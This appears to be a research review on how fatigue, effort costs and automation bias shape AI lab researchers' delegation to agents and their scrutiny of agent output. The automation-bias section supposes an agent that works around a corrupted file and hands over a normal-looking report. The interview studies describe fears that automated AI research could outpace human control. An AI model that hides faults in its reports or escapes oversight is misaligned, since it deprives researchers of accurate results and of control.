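A researcher racing a rival wants results sooner, whether or not she is tired. Fatigue seems instead to make hard thinking feel more burdensome. Psychologists have studied this with card games, memory tests and small cash rewards. Those experiments didn't let participants hand a research project to an AI agent, so they support the link between fatigue and delegation only indirectly.

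### The preference for easier thinking

Psychologists assumed for decades that people avoid mental effort, but they rarely tested it directly. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, asked 43 people to choose between two decks of cards on a screen 500 times. Each card showed a coloured number. Participants said whether a blue number was less than five, or whether a purple number was even. The colour matched the previous card's 90% of the time in one deck and only 10% of the time in the other. Switching between the two questions is harder than repeating one of them, so the second deck demanded more thought for the same reward. The researchers did not tell participants about this difference.

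On average, participants chose the easier deck 68% of the time. The researchers had told them the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they weren't trying to finish early. A wish to avoid mistakes doesn't explain the preference either, since the fourteen people who made more errors on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. Another twelve, who said they had never noticed a difference between the decks, chose the easier one 71% of the time.

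The same team found that people would even lose time to avoid a mental switch. In a game about filling or clearing a grid of squares, the grid sometimes changed suddenly so that reversing course became the quicker way to win. Unpaid participants then stuck with the slower course 43% of the time, but chose it only 34% of the time at the start of a game. Small payments were enough to offset the effort of switching. Among other participants, who earned one or ten cents per finished game, the two figures were 32% and 30%, a difference that could be due to chance.

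*The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports a much larger version of the card experiment, in which 811 people chose the easier option 65% of the time. People with higher IQs avoided the harder option slightly more, so intelligence probably doesn't protect lab staff from this tendency. But the preference is moderate. Participants in both experiments took the harder option about a third of the time, and in *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, people were largely indifferent when the two options were close in difficulty, and some preferred the harder one.

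Whether hard thinking is unpleasant is a separate question, and it matters for people who chose research as a career. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies with 4,670 participants, all using the same questionnaire about how demanding and frustrating a task was. People, including university graduates, found tasks more frustrating when they took more mental effort. *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* (Grund, Roelle and Schmid, 2026) replies that the question about effort measures difficulty, and that the tasks may not have included thinking that people started of their own accord. A researcher who has spent years wanting to understand how a model reasons may enjoy the hardest part of her day, in which case an agent that did it for her would take away something she likes.

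### Effort as a cost

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, proposed that the brain weighs mental effort against what it is likely to achieve. By control they mean the processes that keep a person on a goal despite distractions and habits. Slightly simplified, their formula is:

*expected value of control = sum of (probability of each outcome × its value) − cost of the effort*

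According to the theory, people choose the task and the level of effort for which this value is highest. Suppose a researcher thinks that reading an agent's log closely has a 20% chance of revealing an error, and that catching the error would be worth 50. The expected benefit is 10. If the effort of reading subtracts 6 from that, she gains 4. If it subtracts 12 at the end of a long day, she would lose 2, so she skips the reading.

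She might also skip it for reasons unrelated to fatigue. If she trusts the agent and puts the chance of an error at 5%, the expected benefit falls to 2.5, which is less than the 6 in effort that the reading takes even in the morning. *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* (Frömer, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found that people put in more mental effort when good performance paid more and when their effort made more difference to the result. A skipped check could therefore reflect tiredness, high trust, or a belief that nobody will act on the finding.

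### What a day of hard thinking changes

In the most relevant experiment on fatigue, Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022, *A neuro-metabolic account*) had 40 people do computer tasks for six and a quarter hours, about the length of a working day. Twenty-four of them did hard versions, such as comparing each letter on the screen with the one three letters earlier. The other 16 did easy versions, comparing each letter with the one just before it.

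Between blocks of tasks, everyone chose either a smaller reward with a minor drawback or €50 with a bigger one. The drawback could be a wait, half an hour of difficult mental work, half an hour on an exercise bike, or a risk of winning nothing. The researchers had adjusted the smaller rewards so that each person began the day choosing them about half the time.

Over the day, the people with hard tasks shifted towards options that required less waiting, mental work or cycling, but not towards less risky ones. The people with easy tasks showed no such shift. Both groups had spent the same amount of time at the computer, so time alone can't explain the difference. Boredom probably can't either, since the easy tasks were hardly more exciting.

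The people with hard tasks reported about the same increase in fatigue as the others, perhaps because neither group knew what the other was doing, or because people are poor judges of their own fatigue. Surveying lab staff about how tired they feel could miss the kind of fatigue that changes their choices.

The hard tasks did not make accuracy fall faster either. Everyone kept answering correctly more than 80% of the time, which Wiehler and colleagues attribute to the money participants earned for correct answers. If research works the same way, a tired researcher may keep up the work that her colleagues notice and reward, but put less effort into work that nobody sees, such as reading an agent's log.

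The team also used brain scans to look for a physical cause. At the end of the day, people given hard tasks had more glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal, in a part of the brain involved in control than people given easy ones. The researchers suggest that the brain makes control more effortful to keep glutamate from building up. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence on choices. The team had expected glutamate concentration to rise in the hard group, but the difference came mostly from a fall in the easy group. The researchers also acknowledge that their results are correlational.

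A second experiment supports this. In *The Neurobiology of Cognitive Fatigue and Its Influence on Effort-Based Choice*, Steward, Looi and Chib (2025) had people choose how much effort to make for a reward, before and after bouts of tiring mental work. Once fatigued, they more often gave up larger rewards that required more effort. The experiment had only 28 participants, so the result needs repeating with a larger group.

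Feeling tired may not be enough to make someone delegate. In *Perceived fatigue does not alter effort-based decision making*, 22 men who felt fatigued made much the same choices about physical effort as before, but were less confident that they could perform the actions. Lower confidence might still encourage delegation, because people who doubt their abilities tend to rely more on tools.

The effects of fatigue also pass, at least partly. *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* distinguishes a part of fatigue that short rests relieve from a part that they don't, and both made people less willing to work for a reward. Enthusiasm for automated research can last for months, and habit might explain how temporary fatigue leads to it. In one of Kool and colleagues' experiments, participants had no preference in the first five minutes but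 strongly preferred the easier option by the third five-minute run, after they had learned which one it was. A researcher who hands work to agents when she is tired might likewise learn that delegating is easier and keep doing it when she is rested. This is conjecture, but an experimenter could test it by following new users of an agent for several weeks.

### Ego depletion

An older theory, ego depletion, would have made the argument much simpler. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues introduced the term in 1998 for the idea that self-control draws on a limited store, which any act of willpower temporarily runs down. In a typical experiment, one group first does a task that takes self-control, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Both groups then do another such task, and the first group should do worse.

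Published studies seemed to support this strongly. Hagger and Chatzisarantis analyzed those studies and found a medium-sized effect of 0.62 standard deviations, as they recall in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* (2016). Another team then corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects and estimated an effect close to zero.

Hagger helped organise a new test of ego depletion, in which 23 laboratories followed the same plan with a total of 2,141 participants. In *Developing an open science ‘mindset’*, he describes the effect as trivial and "not discernible from zero". *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* reports another failure to find ego depletion, using data from Many Labs 3, a large replication project.

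Some psychologists think these tests were too weak. In *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, a commentary on the 23-laboratory study, Dang (2016) points out that people in the original version first got used to crossing out every letter *e* in a text, then had to resist the habit under more complicated rules. The replication used the complicated rules without first building the habit. In *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, Englert and Bertrams (2021) argue that a later multi-site test also didn't settle whether the effect exists. Even if they are right, an effect that many laboratories struggle to produce on purpose is a poor basis for predicting what happens at an AI company.

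The evidence that long, demanding work causes fatigue has held up better. *Effort-based decision-making and cognitive fatigue*, an editorial, summarises four experiments in which such work made people perform worse. In one, people pointed at targets less well after 32 minutes of a difficult memory task, and recordings of their brain activity suggested they were still fatigued 20 minutes later.

This explanation doesn't depend on willpower being a supply that runs out. Wiehler and colleagues note that higher pay tends to improve people's performance even when they are exhausted, which would be odd if they had no willpower left. Ego depletion implies that a researcher late at night might be unable to check a result properly, but if she weighs effort against reward, she can still do it and just needs a better reason than she would have needed that morning.

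### Reminders, forecasts and agents

Cognitive offloading is closer to delegation than choosing an easier deck of cards is, because a participant who picks the easier deck still does all the work. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines the term as using physical action to reduce the thinking a task requires, such as setting a phone reminder for an appointment. An agent takes over much more than a reminder does, because it also does the reasoning.

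Experimenters often let people choose between remembering something unaided for a full reward and setting a reminder for a smaller one. According to *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, a review of this research, people set more reminders than would earn them the most, partly because they underestimate their own memory. But in one experiment, a group that training had made overconfident still used too many reminders, possibly to save effort. *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* adds that people may want more predictable results, or may not want to look stupid by making errors. Either motive could also lead a rested researcher to delegate.

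Chiu and Gilbert (2023) found in *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading* that people use reminders less when setting them takes more physical effort. Researchers are probably also less likely to delegate a question to an AI agent when the question takes a long time to explain.

Trust matters too, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* describes experiments in which Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it, even when the human forecasters' errors were nearly twice as large. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* recounts the opposite finding by Jennifer Logg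 and colleagues, algorithm appreciation, in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's.

Task difficulty may be one reason people delegate. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* reports that people relied more on algorithms as a task became harder. If fatigue makes the same task feel harder, tired people might also rely on algorithms more, but the experiment varied the difficulty of the task, not how tired people were.

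Researchers at AI labs have seen agents fail many times, so they should be especially prone to algorithm aversion. Some distrust would be sensible, and *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some scholars use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, which an agent that fails at half its tasks often isn't. But an agent can save a researcher days of work, while a forecasting algorithm saves its user very little, so she may distrust the agent more and still use it far more.

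### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a researcher needs to find out whether a change to the training data made a model worse at arithmetic. If she does the work herself, it takes 8 hours and the result is worth 100 to her. If she delegates it to an agent and checks the result, it takes 4 hours of her time and the result is worth 95, because she may miss something. If she delegates it and doesn't check, it takes 1 hour and the result is worth 70.

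The net value of each option is its value minus the effort she puts in. If she counts an hour of effort as 5, for example, doing the work herself has a net value of 100 − 8 × 5 = 60.

| Option | Hours | Worth | Net value if an hour costs 1 | If an hour costs 5 | If an hour costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do it herself | 8 | 100 | **92** | 60 | 4 |
| Delegate and check | 4 | 95 | 91 | **75** | 47 |
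| Delegate without checking | 1 | 70 | 69 | 65 | **58** |

When an hour of her time is worth 1, she does the work herself. At 5 she delegates and checks the result, and at 12 she delegates without checking. She starts delegating once an hour is worth more than 1.25. Checking takes 3 hours and adds 25 to the value of the result, so she stops checking once an hour is worth more than 25/3, or about 8.3.

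Fatigue can therefore lead the researcher to delegate a task and skip checking the result, even when her reasoning is sound. She knows that the unchecked result is worth less, and she is right that checking it would take more effort than it was worth to her. Her lab may still be worse off, because the 70 counts only the result's value to her and leaves out the harm to a colleague who builds on a wrong answer.

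Being hurried has the same effect as being tired. Suppose she is well rested, so that an hour of effort is a loss of only 5 to her, but she has a paper due and could use each hour to gain 7 elsewhere. Each hour of checking is then a loss of 12 in all, so she skips the check. More sleep would not change her decision because she is already rested, though a later deadline might.

The example also suggests two ways a lab could keep the check without making anyone less tired. At a cost of 12 an hour, the 3-hour check costs 36 and gains 25, so a reward of more than 11 for a documented check would make it worthwhile. Better tools could instead cut the check to 2 hours, which would lower its cost to 24, slightly less than it gains.

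But fatigue doesn't always favour delegation. Suppose the question is so vague that explaining it to the agent takes the researcher 6 extra hours. Delegating now takes 10 hours with a check and 7 without, and doing the work herself is the best option, whether it takes 5 hours or 12.

### Other motives that look like fatigue

A count of delegated tasks is weak evidence of fatigue, because people also delegate for other reasons. The simplest is that the agent gets better results. A researcher with this motive should delegate the tasks at which the agent succeeds most often, and delegate more as soon as a better model arrives. Her choices should hardly differ between Monday morning and the end of a 90-hour week, whereas they should differ if she delegates because she is tired.

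Curiosity is easier to recognise because it often creates work. A curious researcher might give a new agent a problem she has already solved to see how it does, then read the whole log. Someone trying to save effort would do neither. Curiosity should also fade as the agent becomes familiar, while fatigue returns whenever work intensifies before a release.

How a researcher uses the hours that delegation saves can indicate whether she delegated out of ambition. She probably wanted more results if she starts three more experiments, and relief if she goes home. But a manager may have asked for the experiments, which would make them weaker evidence of her own ambition.

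Boredom is harder to separate from fatigue, since dull work can feel more effortful. In *The effects of intrinsic motivation on mental fatigue*, participants reported more mental effort during the blocks of work that motivated them less. What people delegate may help to distinguish the two. A bored researcher would delegate renaming 4,000 files even when well rested, but keep a difficult puzzle. Fatigue should make her more willing to give up the puzzle too.

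Researchers who share the labs' hope that models will help make later models safe should be more eager to delegate safety work than other work, even when the agent saves them no effort. They also have a strong reason to check the agent's output, because a false safety result could be worse than none. But someone who believes there is very little time left might rush the checks, so less checking alone wouldn't prove that a safety researcher was tired.

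A lab could test several of these explanations at once. After a major release, it could give a randomly chosen half of a team two days off and extend their deadlines by two days so that they don't return to a bigger rush. For the following week, everyone would use the same model and receive similar tasks. If the rested half delegated less and spent longer on each check, fatigue would be part of the explanation. If the two halves behaved alike, the lab would have to look to the other motives. It could also ask people why they delegate, but Wiehler and colleagues' results suggest that tired people don't always know how tired they are.

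## What do lab staff say about handing research to models?

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about what they hand to Claude and why. The research team, led by Saffron Huang, also interviewed 53 of the respondents and analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff working with Claude Code. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), published that December, is probably the most detailed public account of why people at a leading lab delegate work to models, though it comes from their employer.

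### What Anthropic's staff hand over

Huang's team got 68 of the responses by posting the survey in Slack channels. It also messaged 207 people on 20 teams, of whom 64 replied, and it interviewed the first 53 people to respond. People with strong feelings about Claude, good or bad, may have been quicker to answer. The first item in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is the respondent's name, so nobody answered anonymously, and an employee who checked Claude's work less than she should had a reason not to admit it.

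On average, respondents used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier by their own recollection. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work, the lowest of five options, which includes those who could fully delegate nothing. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, and others to mean light checking. Under the first reading, a researcher who gave Claude every task but read every line of its output could choose the lowest option.

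Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. They mentioned data dashboards, documentation, tests, and exploratory work that would have taken too long by hand. On the pretraining team, building new features made up 54.6% of Claude Code use, and much of that was running extra experiments. One researcher ran many copies of Claude on different approaches to the same problem and found the extra breadth exciting.

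This new work seems to reflect ambition or curiosity more than a desire for relief from overwork, because nobody would have had to do it otherwise. The 27% figure is rough because respondents chose from ranges 20 percentage points wide.

Staff mostly kept strategy and design decisions for themselves, along with anything that depended on "taste" or on knowing the organisation. Several said they delegated more as models improved. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. The interviews can't establish how often Claude was wrong, so they can't show whether this growing trust is complacency.

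The transcripts suggest staff were already leaving Claude alone for longer. Between February and August 2025, the average transcript's longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Staff who said they supervised Claude closely were therefore interrupting it less. They may still have checked its work just as much, because transcripts don't record when someone reads a result.

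Some staff worried about losing the ability to check Claude's work. Huang's team calls this the "paradox of supervision", because people need coding skills to supervise Claude and may lose those skills by letting it write the code. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of mistake that only someone with experience would recognise. One respondent worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to work without it. A few engineers occasionally solved problems without Claude to keep their skills, while others thought their old skills would come back if they needed them.

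If the worried staff are right, delegation could weaken scrutiny even at a lab where researchers are well rested. A researcher who has not debugged a training run herself for two years may no longer recognize a suspicious one.

These answers are more than a year old. The most capable models available at the time were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's measured research and development, so few people there would probably still choose 0–20%. Their reasons for delegating may have changed less than the amount they delegate.

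### Expecting automation and wanting it

Heavy use of agents is a poor measure of enthusiasm. A researcher may use an agent all day but dislike working that way, and she may expect it to take over her job without wanting it to.

Some of the people Anthropic interviewed use Claude happily, while others use it with regret. A company's statistics would count them all as users. One engineer felt "quite excited" to get so much more done, and had realised that the results mattered more than the coding. Another found that a day of prompting was "not very fun or fulfilling". Someone else felt they were coming to work every day to put themselves out of a job.

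A later survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), compared the expectations of 1,334 Anthropic employees with those of 10,980 US adults. Among the employees, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the employees, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

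*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (roughly, "A study of differences in expectations of AI progress by 2030"; 박, 2026) summarises the methods in Korean. Anthropic polled staff in all departments from 9 to 12 August 2026, so the answers come from salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed the US adults through an opt-in online panel. Respondents there could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. Employees who were unsure could only skip the question, so some may have guessed.

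The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about the future and about how much time AI saves. Of the people who use AI at work, 59% of the employees and 26% of the US adults said that it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less. If the employees are even roughly right, they have a strong reason to delegate that is unrelated to fatigue. But such estimates can be wrong. Huang's team cites an earlier METR study in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped up their work on code they knew well.

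The survey answers don't show how many employees want their own work automated. The survey's main topics were AI's abilities, adoption and autonomy, the time it saves, and whether displaced workers find new jobs. The question about a Nobel-level discovery concerned only what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone would use it, so someone who dreads such a system could answer yes as readily as someone who looks forward to it. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

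### Fearing automation and delegating anyway

Earlier interviews also focused on what AI would be able to do, rather than on why people delegate to it. Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers for a 2024 report, mainly about which research tasks AI might take over and when. In March 2025 the research organisation Forethought published interviews with five researchers about a hypothetical full automation of AI research and what would then hold progress back.

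Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) focused more on danger in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants said it would amplify other AI risks. In 17, they feared that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

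Only seven of the 25 participants worked at a leading AI company when interviewed, and four more had done so before. The other 14 came from universities, nonprofits and other firms. Ten participants joined through professional connections or another participant's recommendation, and seven because they had published on related subjects. Claude sorted the participants' positions for the study's main comparisons, and Field alone developed the categories for recurring themes. The interviews are therefore good evidence that some well-informed people hold these views, but not of how common the views are among lab staff.

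Current lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current models could produce a field-changing idea, partly because it is hard to tell in advance which ideas will change a field. Two participants thought the hard part was separating good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both. If they are right, judging results may be among the last parts of research that people can safely hand over.

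Participants offered several explanations for the divide, none involving working hours. A former lab researcher thought that people in the labs had seen firsthand how fast models improved. Others said that strong believers choose to join labs, or that labs exaggerate because they depend on investors. Lab researchers described regular conversations about self-improving AI that their leaders encouraged. A new employee could absorb a lab's expectations this way within months, whether or not she was tired. One academic, by contrast, said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

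A much larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found less concern about the most extreme dangers. It received 4,260 usable responses in summer 2024, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. When asked for the one thing that worried them most, 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and about 11% named malicious use. Part of the difference comes from the question, because someone can think automated research is among the most urgent risks and still worry most about something else. The survey also took place a year before Field's interviews, and probably few of its respondents worked at the leading labs.

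A researcher who believes that automated AI research is dangerous can still delegate work to an agent every day. If she is one of 1,000 researchers at a lab who all delegate equally, stopping would reduce the lab's delegation by 0.1% but might halve her own output. She could reasonably want everyone to stop, yet keep using agents herself until they do. July's call for the US government to support tools for slowing automated research appealed to lab employees in roughly this position.

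A researcher who fears a model that designs its own successor may also think the danger lies in a later stage, and see no harm in asking Claude to find a bug in a plotting script. But the change is gradual. Each better model takes over a slightly larger task, and there may never be a step that looks different from the last. Or she may share the labs' hope that agents will help make later models safe.

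In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes delegating a growing share of AI development to its models, and warns that AI able to build its own successor might make people more likely to lose control. Staff who delegate work to models every day at such a company may feel enthusiastic, resigned, or alternate between the two.

### Do they mention tiredness or competition?

Huang's team grouped its interviewees' reasons for delegating into six kinds. None of the six is tiredness, long hours or competition with other labs. The right-hand column below is conjecture about whether fatigue could strengthen each reason.

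| Staff delegate a task if | Example from the interviews | Would tiredness strengthen the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| it is simple but unfamiliar | Routine infrastructure problems | Probably little, since the person lacks the knowledge when rested too |
| it is easy to verify | Work that takes far less effort to check than to create | Yes, if long checks feel worse late in the day |
| it is self-contained | One component that depends little on the rest of a project | Somewhat, because there is less to explain |
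| code quality isn't critical | Throwaway debugging or research code | Yes, if a tired person decides that more of her code isn't critical |
| it is repetitive or boring | Work that someone feels "resistance" to starting | Yes |
| asking is faster than doing | Tasks longer than about ten minutes | Unclear, because writing the request also takes effort |

Most of these reasons would make sense to a rested person. The one about easy verification suggests that staff considered checking when they chose what to hand over, which is the opposite of what the scrutiny link predicts. Throwaway research code is more worrying because a researcher may delete the code after one experiment and keep the conclusion, so an error in code that nobody thought critical can affect a paper or a training decision.

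A few people came close to describing fatigue. One said that when they felt "a lot of resistance" to a task, it was often easier to start a conversation with Claude about it. Another said that Claude greatly reduced the energy they needed to start on a problem. That resembles the effort-avoidance experiments, in which people chose the easier of two tasks, but the same person also said they were now willing to tackle many more problems.

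Only one person quoted in the study mentioned time pressure. A backend engineer, who usually works on the parts of software that users don't see, said they couldn't have built a complex interface without Claude, "definitely not on time". The main obstacle was the engineer's lack of skill, which mattered because of the deadline. Nobody quoted mentioned a rival lab.

Staff may not have mentioned fatigue because none of the survey's 24 questions was about hours, workload, fatigue or competition. One asked how much of the work they did with Claude they would not have enjoyed doing themselves, and the average answer was 44%. In the interviews they could have brought up exhaustion themselves, but they were talking to colleagues at a company that knew their names, which may have discouraged them. Huang's team published some unflattering remarks, so it probably didn't leave out every complaint. The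 study is weak evidence against fatigue being a reason that staff recognise and are willing to give, and it can't rule out an influence that they don't notice.

Field and colleagues didn't ask about workload or fatigue either. Their participants often brought up competition, but as a motive for companies. In 12 interviews, participants suggested that labs would keep their best research models to themselves to avoid helping rivals, and in three they worried that commercial pressure would push companies to use such models too quickly. Field and colleagues don't report anyone saying that competition made them delegate more of their own work. One lab researcher did call human time a "massive binding constraint" on progress that automation would remove, but was referring to speed rather than exhaustion.

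Later accounts from Anthropic do describe overload, but as a result of delegation. The headline complaint in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, is having too many agents to attend to. Someone in that position might want to delegate less, or might want an agent to manage the others.

### A study that would test the delegation link

No published study appears to have measured both fatigue and attitudes to automation in the same lab staff, so the link between fatigue and delegation has not been tested directly. Neither the company accounts of delegation nor the press reports of tiredness cover both.

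An outside research group could run such a test by following about 200 researchers at several labs for twelve weeks, including at least one major release. Each morning, before opening any agents, the researchers would report in under a minute how they had slept and how tired they felt. Because people can misjudge their own fatigue, the group would also record their working hours over the previous few days. The labs would supply records of what each person delegated, and to which model, but would never see the fatigue answers. Labs could probably do this, since Wilmers and colleagues have already followed individual Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

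The group would have to compare the share of suitable tasks that researchers delegate, not the total number. Suppose a researcher has 10 suitable tasks in a quiet week and delegates 4, then has 20 in the week before a release and delegates 8. Her share is still 40%, so she is no keener to delegate than before. If she delegates 12 of the 20, her share has risen to 60%, which could mean she has become keener.

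That change could come from the deadline or from lost sleep. To separate them, the group could compare equally busy days on which the same person was more or less tired. A share of 60% after bad nights and 40% after good ones would suggest fatigue, while 60% on every busy day, regardless of sleep, would suggest time pressure.

The mix of tasks may also change. Before a release, when everyone is exhausted, there may be more routine testing, which is easy to delegate. The group could control for this by offering each researcher the same kind of half-hour task at random times during the study. She could do it herself for full payment, or give it to an agent and be paid slightly less. If she delegated more often when she was tired, the mix of tasks couldn't be the reason.

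Even that would only be evidence about use. To measure enthusiasm, the group would ask the researcher once a week whether she enjoyed working with agents, how much of her job she expected them to take over, and how much she wanted them to take over. The last answer matters most for the claim. If it rose in the weeks before a release and fell after a holiday, tiredness would be making her keener on automated research. If she delegated more when tired but her answer stayed the same, fatigue would be affecting her use of agents but not her opinion of automation.

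## What do experiments on automation bias and complacency show?

Delegation turns researchers into supervisors, and people tend to be bad at supervising machines. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed industrial plants where computers had taken over most of the control work, leaving operators to watch the computer and step in when it failed. She argued that people are poor at watching, and that automation takes away the practice they need to step in.

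In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for months may be clumsy when he has to take over because something has gone wrong and the plant is hardest to control.

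A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge those decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Automation can also hide faults. A control system may compensate for a slow pipe leak, keeping the readings normal until it can't compensate any further. Similarly, an agent that works around a corrupted data file might hand over a report that looks normal.

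Some problems with automating plant control should be milder in AI research, because a researcher rarely has to react within seconds and can stop an agent and rerun its experiment. The two fields are more alike in the risk of losing skills, which some of Anthropic's engineers fear. But Bainbridge's paper is mostly an argument, based on observations of plants and on other people's studies.

### Missed failures and wrong instructions

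Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation steered with a joystick, managed the fuel, and supervised an automated system that corrected engine faults. They had to notice when the system missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

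Volunteers whose system had constant reliability caught only about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose system varied in reliability caught about four fifths. But when volunteers only had to watch the system, they detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Poor monitoring therefore depended on having other things to do. A researcher who reads one agent's report in a quiet hour is much like the volunteers who only had to watch, while one who is running four agents and writing a paper is closer to those who also had to fly.

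Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that covered omission and commission errors. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students tracked a moving target, reported when they passed points on a map, and pressed buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced each event and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

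| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct, of the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the right answer was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. Asking researchers in a lab how much they trust their agents might therefore reveal little about how carefully they check the agents' work.

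Both experiments measured behaviour, but under conditions closer to those of a cockpit than an office. A gauge in Skitka's simulation stayed in the red for only ten seconds, whereas a dataset stays mislabelled until someone corrects it, so a researcher has far more chances to catch the error. But unlike Skitka's participants, she has no infallible source to compare with the agent's report.

### The role of attention

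Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on attention. Someone with several tasks moves attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. Usually nothing bad happens, so the habit gets stronger. When the machine fails, the person misses the problem or follows a wrong instruction without looking at the evidence against it.

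People may follow wrong advice even after looking at the evidence against it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran experiments with a simulated control task and distinguished three ways people come to follow wrong advice. Some don't finish checking, some see the contradictory information but discount it, and some look at it without taking it in. A researcher might leave a training log unopened, open it and explain away a strange spike, or scroll past the spike while thinking about her next meeting. A lab that recorded only which files she opened would catch only the first lapse.

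Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. This makes sense if attention is the cause, because practice with a reliable system consists mostly of occasions when failing to check does no harm. A researcher may therefore be less watchful after a year of working with agents than she was in her first week, unless the agents fail often enough to remind her to check.

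The review also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. One kind of training did reduce commission errors in Skitka's later work, so this conclusion is slightly too strong if "prevent" includes reducing the bias.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Most of the strongest recent experiments come from medicine, where researchers can insert an error and compare the doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the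 recommendations for three of the cases.

Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If all of that loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may never have seen the errors.

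The trial shows that doctors do worse with wrong advice than with right advice. It had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better on their own. The 20 hours of training may have prevented some errors, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Experience partly protected radiologists against wrong suggestions in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed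 AI advice, not how well any real product works.

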